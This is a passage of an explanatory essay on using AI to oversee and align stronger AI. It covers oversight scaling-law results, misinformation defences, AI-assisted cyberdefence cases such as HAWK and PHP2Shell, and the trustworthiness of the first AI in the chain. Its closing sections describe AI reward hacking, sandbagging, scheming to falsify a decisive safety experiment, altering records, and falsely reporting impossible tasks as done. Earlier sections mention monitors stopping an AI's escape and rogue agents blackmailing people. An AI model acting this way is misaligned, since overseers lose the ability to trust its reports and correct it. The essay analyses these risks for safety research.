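Bootstrapping depends on oversight continuing to work as AI improves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how the success of oversight depends on the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. It uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91 percent of the time. Each AI model had a general rating, based on how people compared its answers with those of other chatbots, and separate ratings for playing the overseer and the overseen system in four games.

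In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In debate, a judge tries to pick the right answer. In the coding game, an overseer looks for malicious behaviour hidden in a program, and in the wargame, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company. When the overseen system was 400 general points ahead of the overseer, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for the coding game and 9.4 percent for the wargame. The debate result is only slightly better than the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing.

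These estimates already allow for splitting the gap into smaller steps, in which each overseen system becomes the overseer of the next. If both roles benefit equally from general ability, the model that Engels and colleagues use reduces to

chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]^n

Here D is the total gap in rating points, n is the number of steps, and a is the overseer's advantage when both sides have the same general ability.

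Suppose the total gap is 800 points and the overseer has an advantage of 400. Overseeing the strongest system directly succeeds 9 percent of the time. With four steps, each step succeeds 76 percent of the time and the whole chain succeeds 33 percent of the time. With ten steps, each succeeds 86 percent of the time, but the whole chain succeeds only 23 percent of the time because there are more chances to fail. If the overseer has no advantage, a single step succeeds 1 percent of the time, and adding steps lowers the success rate further.

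Small steps therefore help only if overseeing is already the easier job. To succeed 99 percent of the time at each step, an overseer would need to be about 800 points ahead in the game itself. Some of that lead could come from giving the overseer more time, better tools or access to the other system's internal activity, so developers don't have to rely on its intelligence alone.

It also matters which side gains more as models improve. In the debate game, better models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In the coding game, better models gained more as attackers than as overseers, though mainly because their malicious programs were more likely to work, not because the programs were harder to spot.

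The percentages are rough estimates, because the games were simple, the researchers had told the models to misbehave, and the calculation assumes that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely. But they are so far below what bootstrapping needs that modest improvements wouldn't be enough.

### Splitting a fuzzy question

Debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all assume that a person can correctly judge the small pieces. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment research, many of the pieces will be fuzzy too. For example, one part of an overall safety assessment might be deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about Agent N+1. A mistake here could invalidate every assessment that relies on the experiment.

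Splitting the question again may not help. Someone judging the experiment's relevance has to decide whether the two models are similar enough, which is just as fuzzy a question. The dam debate might likewise depend on whether some cracks in the concrete are normal for its age, and no page in the report would settle that.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and say it is an open question how often this is true in alignment research. Even then, the parts may have to be much easier. Suppose an engineer would judge the whole report correctly 70 percent of the time, and the verdict depends on five parts. If the engineer judges each part correctly 90 percent of the time, the chance of getting all five right is only about 59 percent. To match the original 70 percent, the engineer would need to judge each part correctly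 about 93 percent of the time.

The odds are much better if the parts are separate lines of evidence for the same conclusion, so the engineer only has to be right about most of them. With five parts and the same 90 percent accuracy, the engineer gets at least three right about 99 percent of the time. This is the kind of stable argument that prover-estimator debate favours. But the 99 percent figure assumes the engineer's mistakes are independent, and combining evidence with related errors is a serious problem of its own.

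Splitting a hard question should therefore help most when the difficulty is that there is too much to read, and least when nobody knows how to weigh what they have read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods by measuring how closely non-experts with AI help can match experts' verdicts.

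## Using AI against misinformation

A person scrolling through social media has much the same problem as the engineer with the dam report. They have a few seconds for each post and can't check most of what they read. AI adds to the problem by making convincing fakes easy to produce. CyberScoop reports that political campaigns already use deepfakes of their opponents (realistic AI-made images, audio or video). But AI could also help people work out what to believe, and stronger AI might do this better.

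### Detecting AI-made media

A detector is usually an AI model trained on many genuine and AI-made examples. It learns to recognise traces that people overlook, such as unnatural noise in an image or oddly predictable wording in an article. It then scores each new item, and the operator sets the score above which an item counts as fake.

Most of what people post is genuine, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 percent of items are fake, and that a detector catches 95 percent of the fakes but wrongly flags 5 percent of the genuine items. Out of 10,000 items, 100 are fake and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 genuine ones. The share of flagged items that are really fake is

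95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16 percent

A platform that deleted everything the detector flagged would remove about five genuine items for every fake. Catching more fakes would hardly help, since even if the detector caught all 100 fakes, only 17 percent of the items it flagged would be fake. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of genuine items, about 91 percent of the flagged items would be fake.

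A detector's flags are also more reliable on items that somebody already has reason to doubt. If 30 percent of the videos that users report are fake, then about 89 percent of the reported videos that the original detector flags will be fake. The detector can therefore be more useful to a newsroom checking a suspicious clip than to a platform scanning everything.

Error rates like these don't last, because new generators leave different traces and a forger with access to a detector can keep altering a fake until it passes. Detectors also don't measure whether an item is misleading. A real photograph of a flood from ten years ago becomes misinformation when someone posts it as today's news, but a detector will correctly classify it as genuine.

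### Marking where media comes from

Developers can avoid some of this guesswork by having their AI leave a hidden mark, or watermark, in its output. One method for text uses a secret key. Before the AI picks each word, a program uses the key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then nudges the AI towards green words. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can check for the watermark by counting the green words.

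A 200-word text without the watermark should contain about 100 green words, typically varying by about 7. Fewer than one in ten million such texts would contain at least 140. False alarms this rare would solve the base-rate problem. But short texts provide too little evidence, since one in six unmarked ten-word posts has at least seven green words. Rewording also weakens the mark. If a forger has another model paraphrase the text and the count falls to 110, chance could easily explain the result. Watermarks in images and video, such as Google's SynthID, hide a pattern in the pixels, which heavy editing can damage.

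A more basic weakness is that forgers don't have to use an AI that leaves a watermark. Anyone running an open model on their own computer can switch the watermark off. Suppose again that 1 percent of items are fake, but that only 30 percent of the fakes carry a mark. About 0.7 percent of the unmarked items are then fake, so the absence of a mark is only weak evidence that an item is real.

Signed provenance records are for people who want to prove that their media is genuine. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. A camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint of the file, adds a record of how someone made or edited it, and signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody changes the file afterwards, it no longer matches the signed fingerprint.

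The signature shows who vouches for a file, not whether the file is truthful. Someone could use a signing camera to photograph a fake on a screen. Screenshots also lose the signature, and most genuine pictures never had one. So a newspaper can use signatures to prove that a photograph is its own, but they don't help a reader judge an anonymous clip from a war zone. Provenance still has one big advantage over detection, which is that it relies on cryptography, so defenders don't need a better AI model than the forger has.

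### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes is a system on the social network X in which volunteers write short, sourced corrections to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The algorithm tries to explain every rating with a simple formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

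It estimates these numbers from the ratings themselves, without labels for which raters are left-wing or right-wing. X uses only the helpfulness number to decide whether to show the note. Suppose viewpoints run from −1 to 1. A note with a helpfulness of 0.1 and a slant of 0.4 gains 0.5 from raters at one end and loses 0.3 from raters at the other. A note with a helpfulness of 0.4 and no slant gains 0.4 from both, so it does better even if more raters like the first note.

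X has let AI systems write notes since September 2025. The largest AI writer is X's own, which Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, describe from inside the company. It works in four stages:

1. One model predicts which posts are likely to end up with a helpful note, based on the post's content, its author's history, and how many people have viewed, shared or replied to it.
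2. Two versions of the chatbot Grok research these posts and draft notes, or decline if a post isn't misleading.
3. Other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike.
4. After submission, a program checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings.

In June 2026 this AI writer produced 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of the notes that X showed to everyone, but used only 22 percent of the volunteers' ratings. The number of helpful notes per day has risen 86 percent since X first allowed AI writers. AI also seems to add to what people do, since 42 percent of posts with a helpful note had only AI notes and 30 percent had only human ones.

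Having AI write more notes won't remove the main limit, which is the raters' attention. A note needs about ten ratings before X will show it, and over half of the undecided notes have fewer. X showed a note on only about 8 to 11 percent of the posts for which the AI writer submitted one, depending on how many users had asked for a note. The AI can also be late, because half of the posts were already more than three hours old when they reached even the fastest list it works from.

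*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides more independent evidence. The researchers ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. X showed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human notes. But AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Among volunteers who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes.

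On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones, and the difference was similar for left-leaning raters. For right-leaning raters it was only about 0.01. The AI writer did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, and it had no tools for detecting watermarks. It also took jokes literally. Of the raters who criticized an AI note, 37 percent said it wasn't needed, compared with 26 percent for human notes.

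Both studies mostly measure whether people liked the notes, which is weaker evidence of accuracy than an expert check. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97 percent of the examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate, but that study predates AI-written notes.

### Chatbots as a source of facts

Many people ask a chatbot instead of reading the notes. Voting rules should be an easy subject for chatbots, because election officials publish the right answers. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a test of seven AI products before the US midterm elections. The non-profit that ran the test took its questions word for word from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions.

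Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained something outdated or wrong, and 5.9 percent could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude was wrong or outdated in one in three answers, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. When researchers asked in Spanish, 32 percent of the questions got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent in English.

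Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, though the non-profit says it got similar results on the website. Either way, the errors occurred because the products failed to find current, publicly available information, not because of any deep difficulty in determining what is true. The gap between the products suggests that developers could fix much of this without stronger AI.

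In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false stories about three quarters of the time. An expert NPR interviewed said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if that many students got it right with a search engine. The political scientist Yamil Velez similarly told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a fair test compares chatbots with what voters would otherwise do, and that few voters would spend hours at the county clerk's office.

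### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

A chatbot can also respond to a person's own reasons for a false belief. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

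Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, so someone who started at 80 would typically end at about 64. The effect lasted at least two months and also appeared among people with entrenched beliefs. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the chatbot's claims true and none false.

Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, later said that Costello and colleagues had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding error had put extra rows into the paper's public data. They released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses, and the effect is still about 20 percent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the finding in two experiments of their own. According to Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations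 can reduce belief in conspiracies*, another study found that the method works whether people think they are talking to an AI or to a person. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, extended the result to antisemitic theories, which are among the oldest and most harmful.

To test why the chatbot lowers belief, *Just the Facts* (2026) changed one feature of it at a time. A chatbot that gave relevant facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade anyone still lowered belief by 11.6 points. One that kept its replies short used about half as many words and lowered belief by 13.8 points. Neither result differed detectably from that of the ordinary version. Most of the effect seems to come from the evidence itself, which suggests that people can change their minds for good reasons.

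The weakness of this approach is that believers have to be willing to talk to the chatbot. These participants had agreed to take part in a study. A person who thinks the government faked the Moon landing may not choose to spend ten minutes with a chatbot that disagrees, especially if they think its developer is part of the conspiracy.

### Does better persuasion help the truth?

AI can change people's minds in favor of false beliefs as well as true ones. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots could push voters in either direction, often moving supporters of the other side by 10 percentage points or more.

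*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of AI persuasion. Across 18,978 text conversations, it compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. In the first experiment, the debaters chose the political issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional fundraisers at persuading participants to donate to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI by 21.3 pence.

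AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, AI only tied with debaters who had trained against it, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

This finding is more worrying than the victory over the debaters, because accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). *Just the Facts* showed that evidence persuades people, but apparently anything that looks like evidence can persuade them, whether or not it is true.

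AI debate is supposed to work because false claims are harder to defend than true ones, but this requires an opponent or a judge who checks the claims. A private conversation usually has neither. A liar can also invent as many claims as he likes, whereas an honest persuader has to find real ones. This hardly matters for an old conspiracy theory, about which there is plenty of evidence. It matters more in the first hours after an attack or a disaster, when an honest persuader may have few established facts to use.

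Influencing people in the real world is much harder than these experiments suggest, whether the aim is to mislead or to correct. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points in another group after a single openly persuasive conversation.

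People don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so the covert arguments probably had few chances to work. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. AI has become very good at getting people to accept a message, but it can't make them read or listen to one. AI's effect on people's political views also shrank over time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later.

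These limits may explain why *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of AI persuasion outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the technology. That is somewhat reassuring, although a successful covert campaign would be hard to find. It is also discouraging for debunking, because a chatbot that corrects people in passing might have as little effect as one that covertly misleads them.

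Warning people that a chatbot intends to persuade them doesn't clearly favour the truth either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), such a warning weakened the chatbot's effect on all 60 British policy questions, by at least 2 points each, whereas a plain label did little. *Just the Facts* found no detectable loss when a debunking chatbot gave a similar warning. However, its estimated effect was 1.8 points smaller with the warning, and the uncertainty allowed for a loss of up to about 6. The two results may therefore not differ at all, so they don't establish that warnings weaken honest arguments less.

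So far there is little reason to think that making AI more persuasive will by itself favour correcting misinformation over spreading it. The conspiracy experiments went well because researchers had given the chatbot a good task and its facts were nearly all accurate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. If listeners can't tell accurate models from inaccurate ones, accuracy depends on the people who build and deploy the AI, who could also decide which positions it will argue for.

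### Deciding what is true

Before developers can train an AI to correct false claims, someone has to decide what is true. Developers of detectors for AI-generated images mostly avoid this problem because they know which images their own models generated. But a company training a fact-checker needs examples of good and bad corrections. If it takes them from an earlier AI model, the new model will learn the earlier one's mistakes, so it won't reliably catch those mistakes when used to check the earlier model.

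For some questions, the company can use an official record. This works well for voting deadlines but badly when the government is a party to the dispute. The company could instead hire professional fact-checkers, who know how to investigate a claim but are few. Many people also distrust them, and a correction is of little use to someone who thinks the other side wrote it.

Community Notes publishes a note only when people who usually disagree agree on it. This avoids the need for an official judge of truth. It also removes partisan errors better than a simple majority would, because one political side can't publish a note just by outvoting the other. But it can't remove a mistake that both sides share, and a true note that one side hates may never appear. The method therefore works better on hoaxes that few people have a stake in than on questions that divide a country.

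X's AI writer makes this weakness more important. X trained one of its two versions of Grok on what raters had found helpful in the past, so it learns to write notes that raters will approve of. These notes are usually accurate and well sourced. Where raters are consistently wrong, though, the model learns to repeat their error more convincingly, which is reward hacking even without any intent to cheat. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that few readers would notice the error.

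AI now writes most of the notes that X shows, so future training data will consist largely of people's reactions to AI writing. Among the human-written notes that Li and Bakker collected, 2.6 percent already cited Grok as a source. If raters ask Grok whether a note by Grok is correct, their approval adds little evidence that it is. Human raters still decide which notes appear, and X publishes the ratings and the algorithm, so outsiders can study the system. But to learn how accurate the published notes are, they would also need experts to check a random sample from scratch.

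## Using AI to defend against AI-enabled cyberattacks

Computer security is one of the more promising areas in which to rely on AI, because a programmer who suspects a security hole can usually settle the matter by testing it, whereas people can argue for days about whether a political claim is misleading. Security is also central to the argument that companies should keep building smarter AI quickly.

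### The argument from defence

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki writes that AI models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. AI agents will be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure, so they could do a lot of damage without a body. Some will work for criminals, and an agent trained to do harm may go further than its operator wanted. Others will pursue their own goals and will bargain with, trick or blackmail people to get help. AI might also help someone create new dangers, such as engineered pathogens.

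Pachocki concludes that society will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He therefore sees defence as the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, though not as an excuse for recklessness. He calls racing ahead at all costs absurd and hopes companies will slow down voluntarily.

The argument contains two claims. The first is that defenders have a "narrow window" in which to better secure critical systems with the best models available. This is hard to dispute, but it is a reason to use existing models, not to train new ones. The second is that defenders will need much smarter models because attackers will have them too. How true this is depends on what other developers do. If they all slowed down together, attackers' models would improve more slowly, and defenders could manage with less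 capable models. The argument is therefore much stronger against one company stopping alone than against an agreement to slow down.

Using AI for cyberdefense also assumes that the defensive AI is aligned. An AI that protects a power grid needs deep access to the grid, so using a misaligned one could be worse than using no AI at all.

### Why software defence suits AI

An AI system looking for security holes can read a program's code, guess where a mistake might be, and write a test that would trigger it on a private copy of the program. If the test triggers the mistake, the flaw is real. Someone then repairs the code, reruns the test to check that it no longer triggers the flaw, and makes sure the rest of the program still works. This is mostly a crisp task, because nobody has to trust the AI's opinion.

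Developers can also search a program for vulnerabilities before attackers can, because they have access to it before release, when it has no users to attack. Once they have a fix, they can send it to every user at almost no cost.

A successful repair shows that one flaw is gone, but others may remain. Suppose a program has 40 serious flaws and defenders repair 95 percent of them. An attacker with an even chance of finding each of the two left has a 75 percent chance of getting in. The defenders' real odds may be better, because defenders and attackers with similar AI tools will tend to find the same flaws, so the ones that defenders miss may be hard for anyone to find.

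### A weakness found before anyone was exposed

A digital signature lets a web browser check that a website is genuine. Quantum computers could break most signature schemes in use today, so in 2022 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked cryptographers for new ones. One candidate was HAWK, whose designers included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch research institute Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026).

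HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Earlier work had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would help an attacker, but had not shown whether an attacker could find one in HAWK. One AI agent made the idea work after another had dismissed it as infeasible.

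For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. A computer doing a billion steps a second would need less than five minutes instead of about 585 years. The larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on July 28. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

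This is close to the best case for AI-assisted defence. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nothing needed repair, and researchers could check the attack by running it.

A second result from the same project was much harder to check. Claude improved an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. The attack needs far too much data for anyone to carry it out, so people had to check the reasoning. Claude took a week to find the improvement, and two researchers needed almost a month to become confident that it was right. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck in cryptography research, though mathematics that a computer can check might partly relieve it.

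### The PHP flaws

About 70 percent of websites run on the programming language PHP. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a website's server without logging in.

A PHP developer had noticed one of the flaws in 2024. According to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026), someone then suggested how an attacker might use it, but nobody found a way that worked, and the security team couldn't agree on a repair. One option would have broken existing websites, another would have made it easier to knock them offline, and a third would have required changes to thousands of add-ons by other developers. The work stalled for months, which the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, later called "a structural failure".

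Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August 2026 with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI paid for. A few weeks later, Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently, using models from Google and OpenAI. Calif said that it had used only generally available models, and that its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model.

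The maintainers planned to give the repairs to the largest web hosts first and publish them on October 22. On October 20, the flaws' official reference numbers began to circulate online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and people copied it before Calif could delete it. The maintainers moved the release up by a day. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline.

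InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the PHP flaws four days before the patches came out. The attacker may have stolen the details or found the flaws independently, which is plausible because Calif and Wiz both found them within weeks.

Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports mass activity by attackers soon after the release. But Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, found no wave of mass hacks nine days after the release. Whittaker attributes this to the early distribution to large hosts and to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

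Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the security industry overreacted. It is hard to tell, since the precautions may be part of the reason so little went wrong. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reports that even after the repairs, a related flaw reopened much the same route into servers in November.

### Why finding flaws faster may not be enough

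A published repair protects only the people who install it, and it shows everyone else where the flaw was. The web-hosting company Falcon Internet (2026) calls such a repair "effectively a map to the vulnerability". If attackers start work when the repair comes out, then

days exposed = days to install the repair − days attackers need to exploit it

or zero if the attackers are slower. If installing a repair takes 30 days and attackers need 20 days to turn it into an attack, systems are exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 2 days, they are exposed for 28. Attackers who knew about the flaw beforehand add to this. A website that took 30 days to install the PHP repairs was at risk for at least 34, counting from the attempt that Amazon recorded.

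The formula doesn't include the time defenders take to find the flaw. Finding more flaws can make things worse for a while. A slow website is exposed for 28 days a year if there is one critical repair, and for 280 days if there are ten spread evenly over the year. The flaws existed before the repairs, and a skilled attacker might have found some of them, but each published repair makes one available to less skilled attackers.

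The exposure in this example would return to zero if the host installed the repair within 2 days, or if a slow host received it 28 days before publication. AI could help by checking in advance whether an update will break a customer's website. But much of the delay has little to do with intelligence. InfoQ describes operators on the day of the PHP release still working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the repair and how to tell whether it had installed properly.

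The need for human review also limits how fast repairs get written. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a member of PHP's small security team has to read every report and try to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. AI that produces more reports gives the team more work.

OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the programme that funded the PHP audit, tries to avoid this by having security engineers check AI findings first and then help write and test the repairs. In its first week, it found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 code changes across 19 projects, according to CyberMaterial. That is impressive for one week, but a proposed change must still go through several steps before it reaches users' computers.

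### Speeding up defence and not attack

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, has a more selective proposal than Pachocki's. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls it "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that people should speed up technology, but favour the kinds that make it easier to protect than to harm. They should also favour technology that spreads power rather than technology that lets a small elite decide what is right for everyone.

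According to ChainCatcher's summary, Buterin argues that the darkest periods of history tend to come when attack has a large advantage over defence, such as when making a virus is easier than developing a vaccine. Better defences would make the world safer without anyone having to win a race or control everybody else. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes. Coinlive reports that, besides better defences, he has proposed legal liability for AI developers and users, and a way to impose a worldwide "soft pause" on AI through its hardware.

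This is hard to apply to AI because the same model can serve both attackers and defenders. An air filter can't be used to infect the people it protects, but a model that finds security holes will find them for anyone who uses it. In Tredger (2026), *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call*, the BBC's cyber correspondent Joe Tidy describes how PHP's developers had only a theoretical worry until researchers used AI to work out an actual attack. The researchers reported it, but a criminal with the same model and knowledge of PHP could have used it.

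Defenders have some lasting advantages. Once everyone has installed a patch for a flaw, no attacker can use that flaw, however good their AI is. Defenders of well-maintained software might therefore have the advantage over attackers in the long run, while old devices that nobody updates become more dangerous. The HAWK case shows that the defenders' advantage is largest before anyone uses a system, when an attack on it is useful only to its designers.

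So Buterin's principle supports particular uses of AI, such as searching software for bugs before its release, much more strongly than it supports making all AI smarter. It also supports some measures that need no AI, such as paying more people to write and test fixes, which would help defenders while giving attackers almost no benefit. Whittaker notes that the PHP Foundation told Reuters its bug reports are increasing while its number of contributors stays about the same.

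### What early access for defenders changes

Even if the same model serves both attackers and defenders, its developer can give defenders access first. In late 2025, software developers had to apply to use Aardvark, OpenAI's tool for finding software flaws, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI has since committed $1 billion to subsidise access for defenders with little money, Constantin reports. When Anthropic published the attack on HAWK, it still had not released Mythos Preview.

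Early access lets defenders search for flaws first, but only for a time. OpenAI says that AI with advanced cyber abilities will almost certainly become available worldwide, and that attackers can already do real harm with weaker models. The head start is useful only if defenders finish their repairs before it runs out. The PHP maintainers released the fix between seven and twelve weeks after Calif discovered the flaw. Adding 30 days for installation gives roughly 80 to 110 days, so a two-month head start would have been too short even if Calif had found the flaw on the first day.

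Restricting a model also doesn't prevent attacks developed with models already on sale, which were all Calif needed. And someone has to decide who counts as a defender. If AI companies decide, large firms will probably find it easier to qualify than a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, and the AI companies will gain the kind of power that Buterin wants to spread out. Giving more people access broadens the defence but makes leaks more likely.

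Once others catch up, attackers will have models roughly as capable as the one that defends against today's attacks, and defenders will need a better one. Each new model therefore starts another limited period in which defenders can fix vulnerabilities before attackers have similar capabilities. A developer that trains stronger models faster than the world can install those fixes would shorten the period it says it wants to use for defense.

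## Whether the first AI in the chain can be trusted

An AI has to be trustworthy before people rely on it to guard a power grid or do safety research. No earlier AI can evaluate Agent 0, the first AI in the bootstrapping plan, so people have to judge it with the methods they already have.

How trustworthy the first AI, Agent 0, must be depends on what people let it decide. If it suggests training methods, it can be wrong most of the time and still be useful, as long as people test its suggestions on data it has never seen. But it has to be both honest and right when it writes the overall safety assessment for its successor, because the developer will act on that assessment. For the plan as a whole, Bowkis and colleagues require at least that Agent 0 isn't scheming, though it may have other faults.

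### Whether a weaker AI is easier to trust

The first AI to do alignment research can be much less capable than the systems it will eventually help to align. This is the usual answer to the objection that it is circular to need an aligned AI to learn how to align AI. This AI might match a good human researcher at mathematics and programming while knowing little about politics or persuasion. Its job is also easier to define than that of an AI meant to look after humanity's interests. If alignment gets harder as AI gets more capable, today's training methods might be good enough for this AI even if they would fail on a superintelligence.

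Critics reply that good research already requires most of the abilities that make AI dangerous. An agent that designs tests for deception has to understand how a model might deceive people and how they would catch it. An agent that runs a project for months has to make plans and find ways around obstacles. If such an agent is as hard to align as the system it is meant to help align, the developer now has two hard alignment problems instead of one.

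The critics can point to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model, as evidence that an AI can become good at sabotage before it becomes good at research. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 was not yet as good as a capable mid-career research engineer. But when Apollo Research, a company that tests models for scheming, measured how well the model could sabotage work, GPT-5.5 beat people on every hard task for which there were human results.

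A narrow assistant also speeds up research less than one might expect. If AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating 90 percent of the work makes research ten times as fast, but making it a thousand times as fast requires automating 99.9 percent. The last few percent would include the hardest judgements, so a developer in a hurry will want a broadly capable agent.

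### Error, reward hacking and scheming

Suppose an agent runs 200 experiments to find out which training methods make a model more honest. Ordinary mistakes, such as bugs in the code, would make some methods look better than they are and others worse, so their effects would partly cancel out. Reviewers could also find these mistakes by rechecking a random sample of the results. If 20 of the 200 results are wrong, a sample of ten has about a 66 percent chance of including at least one of them.

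Reward hacking makes research results look better than they are. An agent that gets credit for successful methods might rerun an experiment until it gets a lucky score, as some of the agents that repaired other models did, or report unfinished work as finished. Doing more research doesn't remove this bias, because the errors push the results in the same direction. But an agent that cheats only to raise its score has no reason to save its cheating for the most important experiments. It will cheat on small tasks too, so people get many chances to notice.

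A scheming AI could do 199 experiments perfectly and falsify the one that decides whether its successor is safe to release. Reviewers who recheck ten at random would have only a 5 percent chance of picking that one, and finding the others sound would give them good reason to trust the AI. It could also deliberately underperform, which people would find hard to distinguish from a lack of ability. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript, any of which could ruin a safety experiment.

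### Cheating on ordinary and impossible tasks

Current models often cheat when a task is impossible. According to developers' system cards cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing an impossible task in 29 percent of samples.

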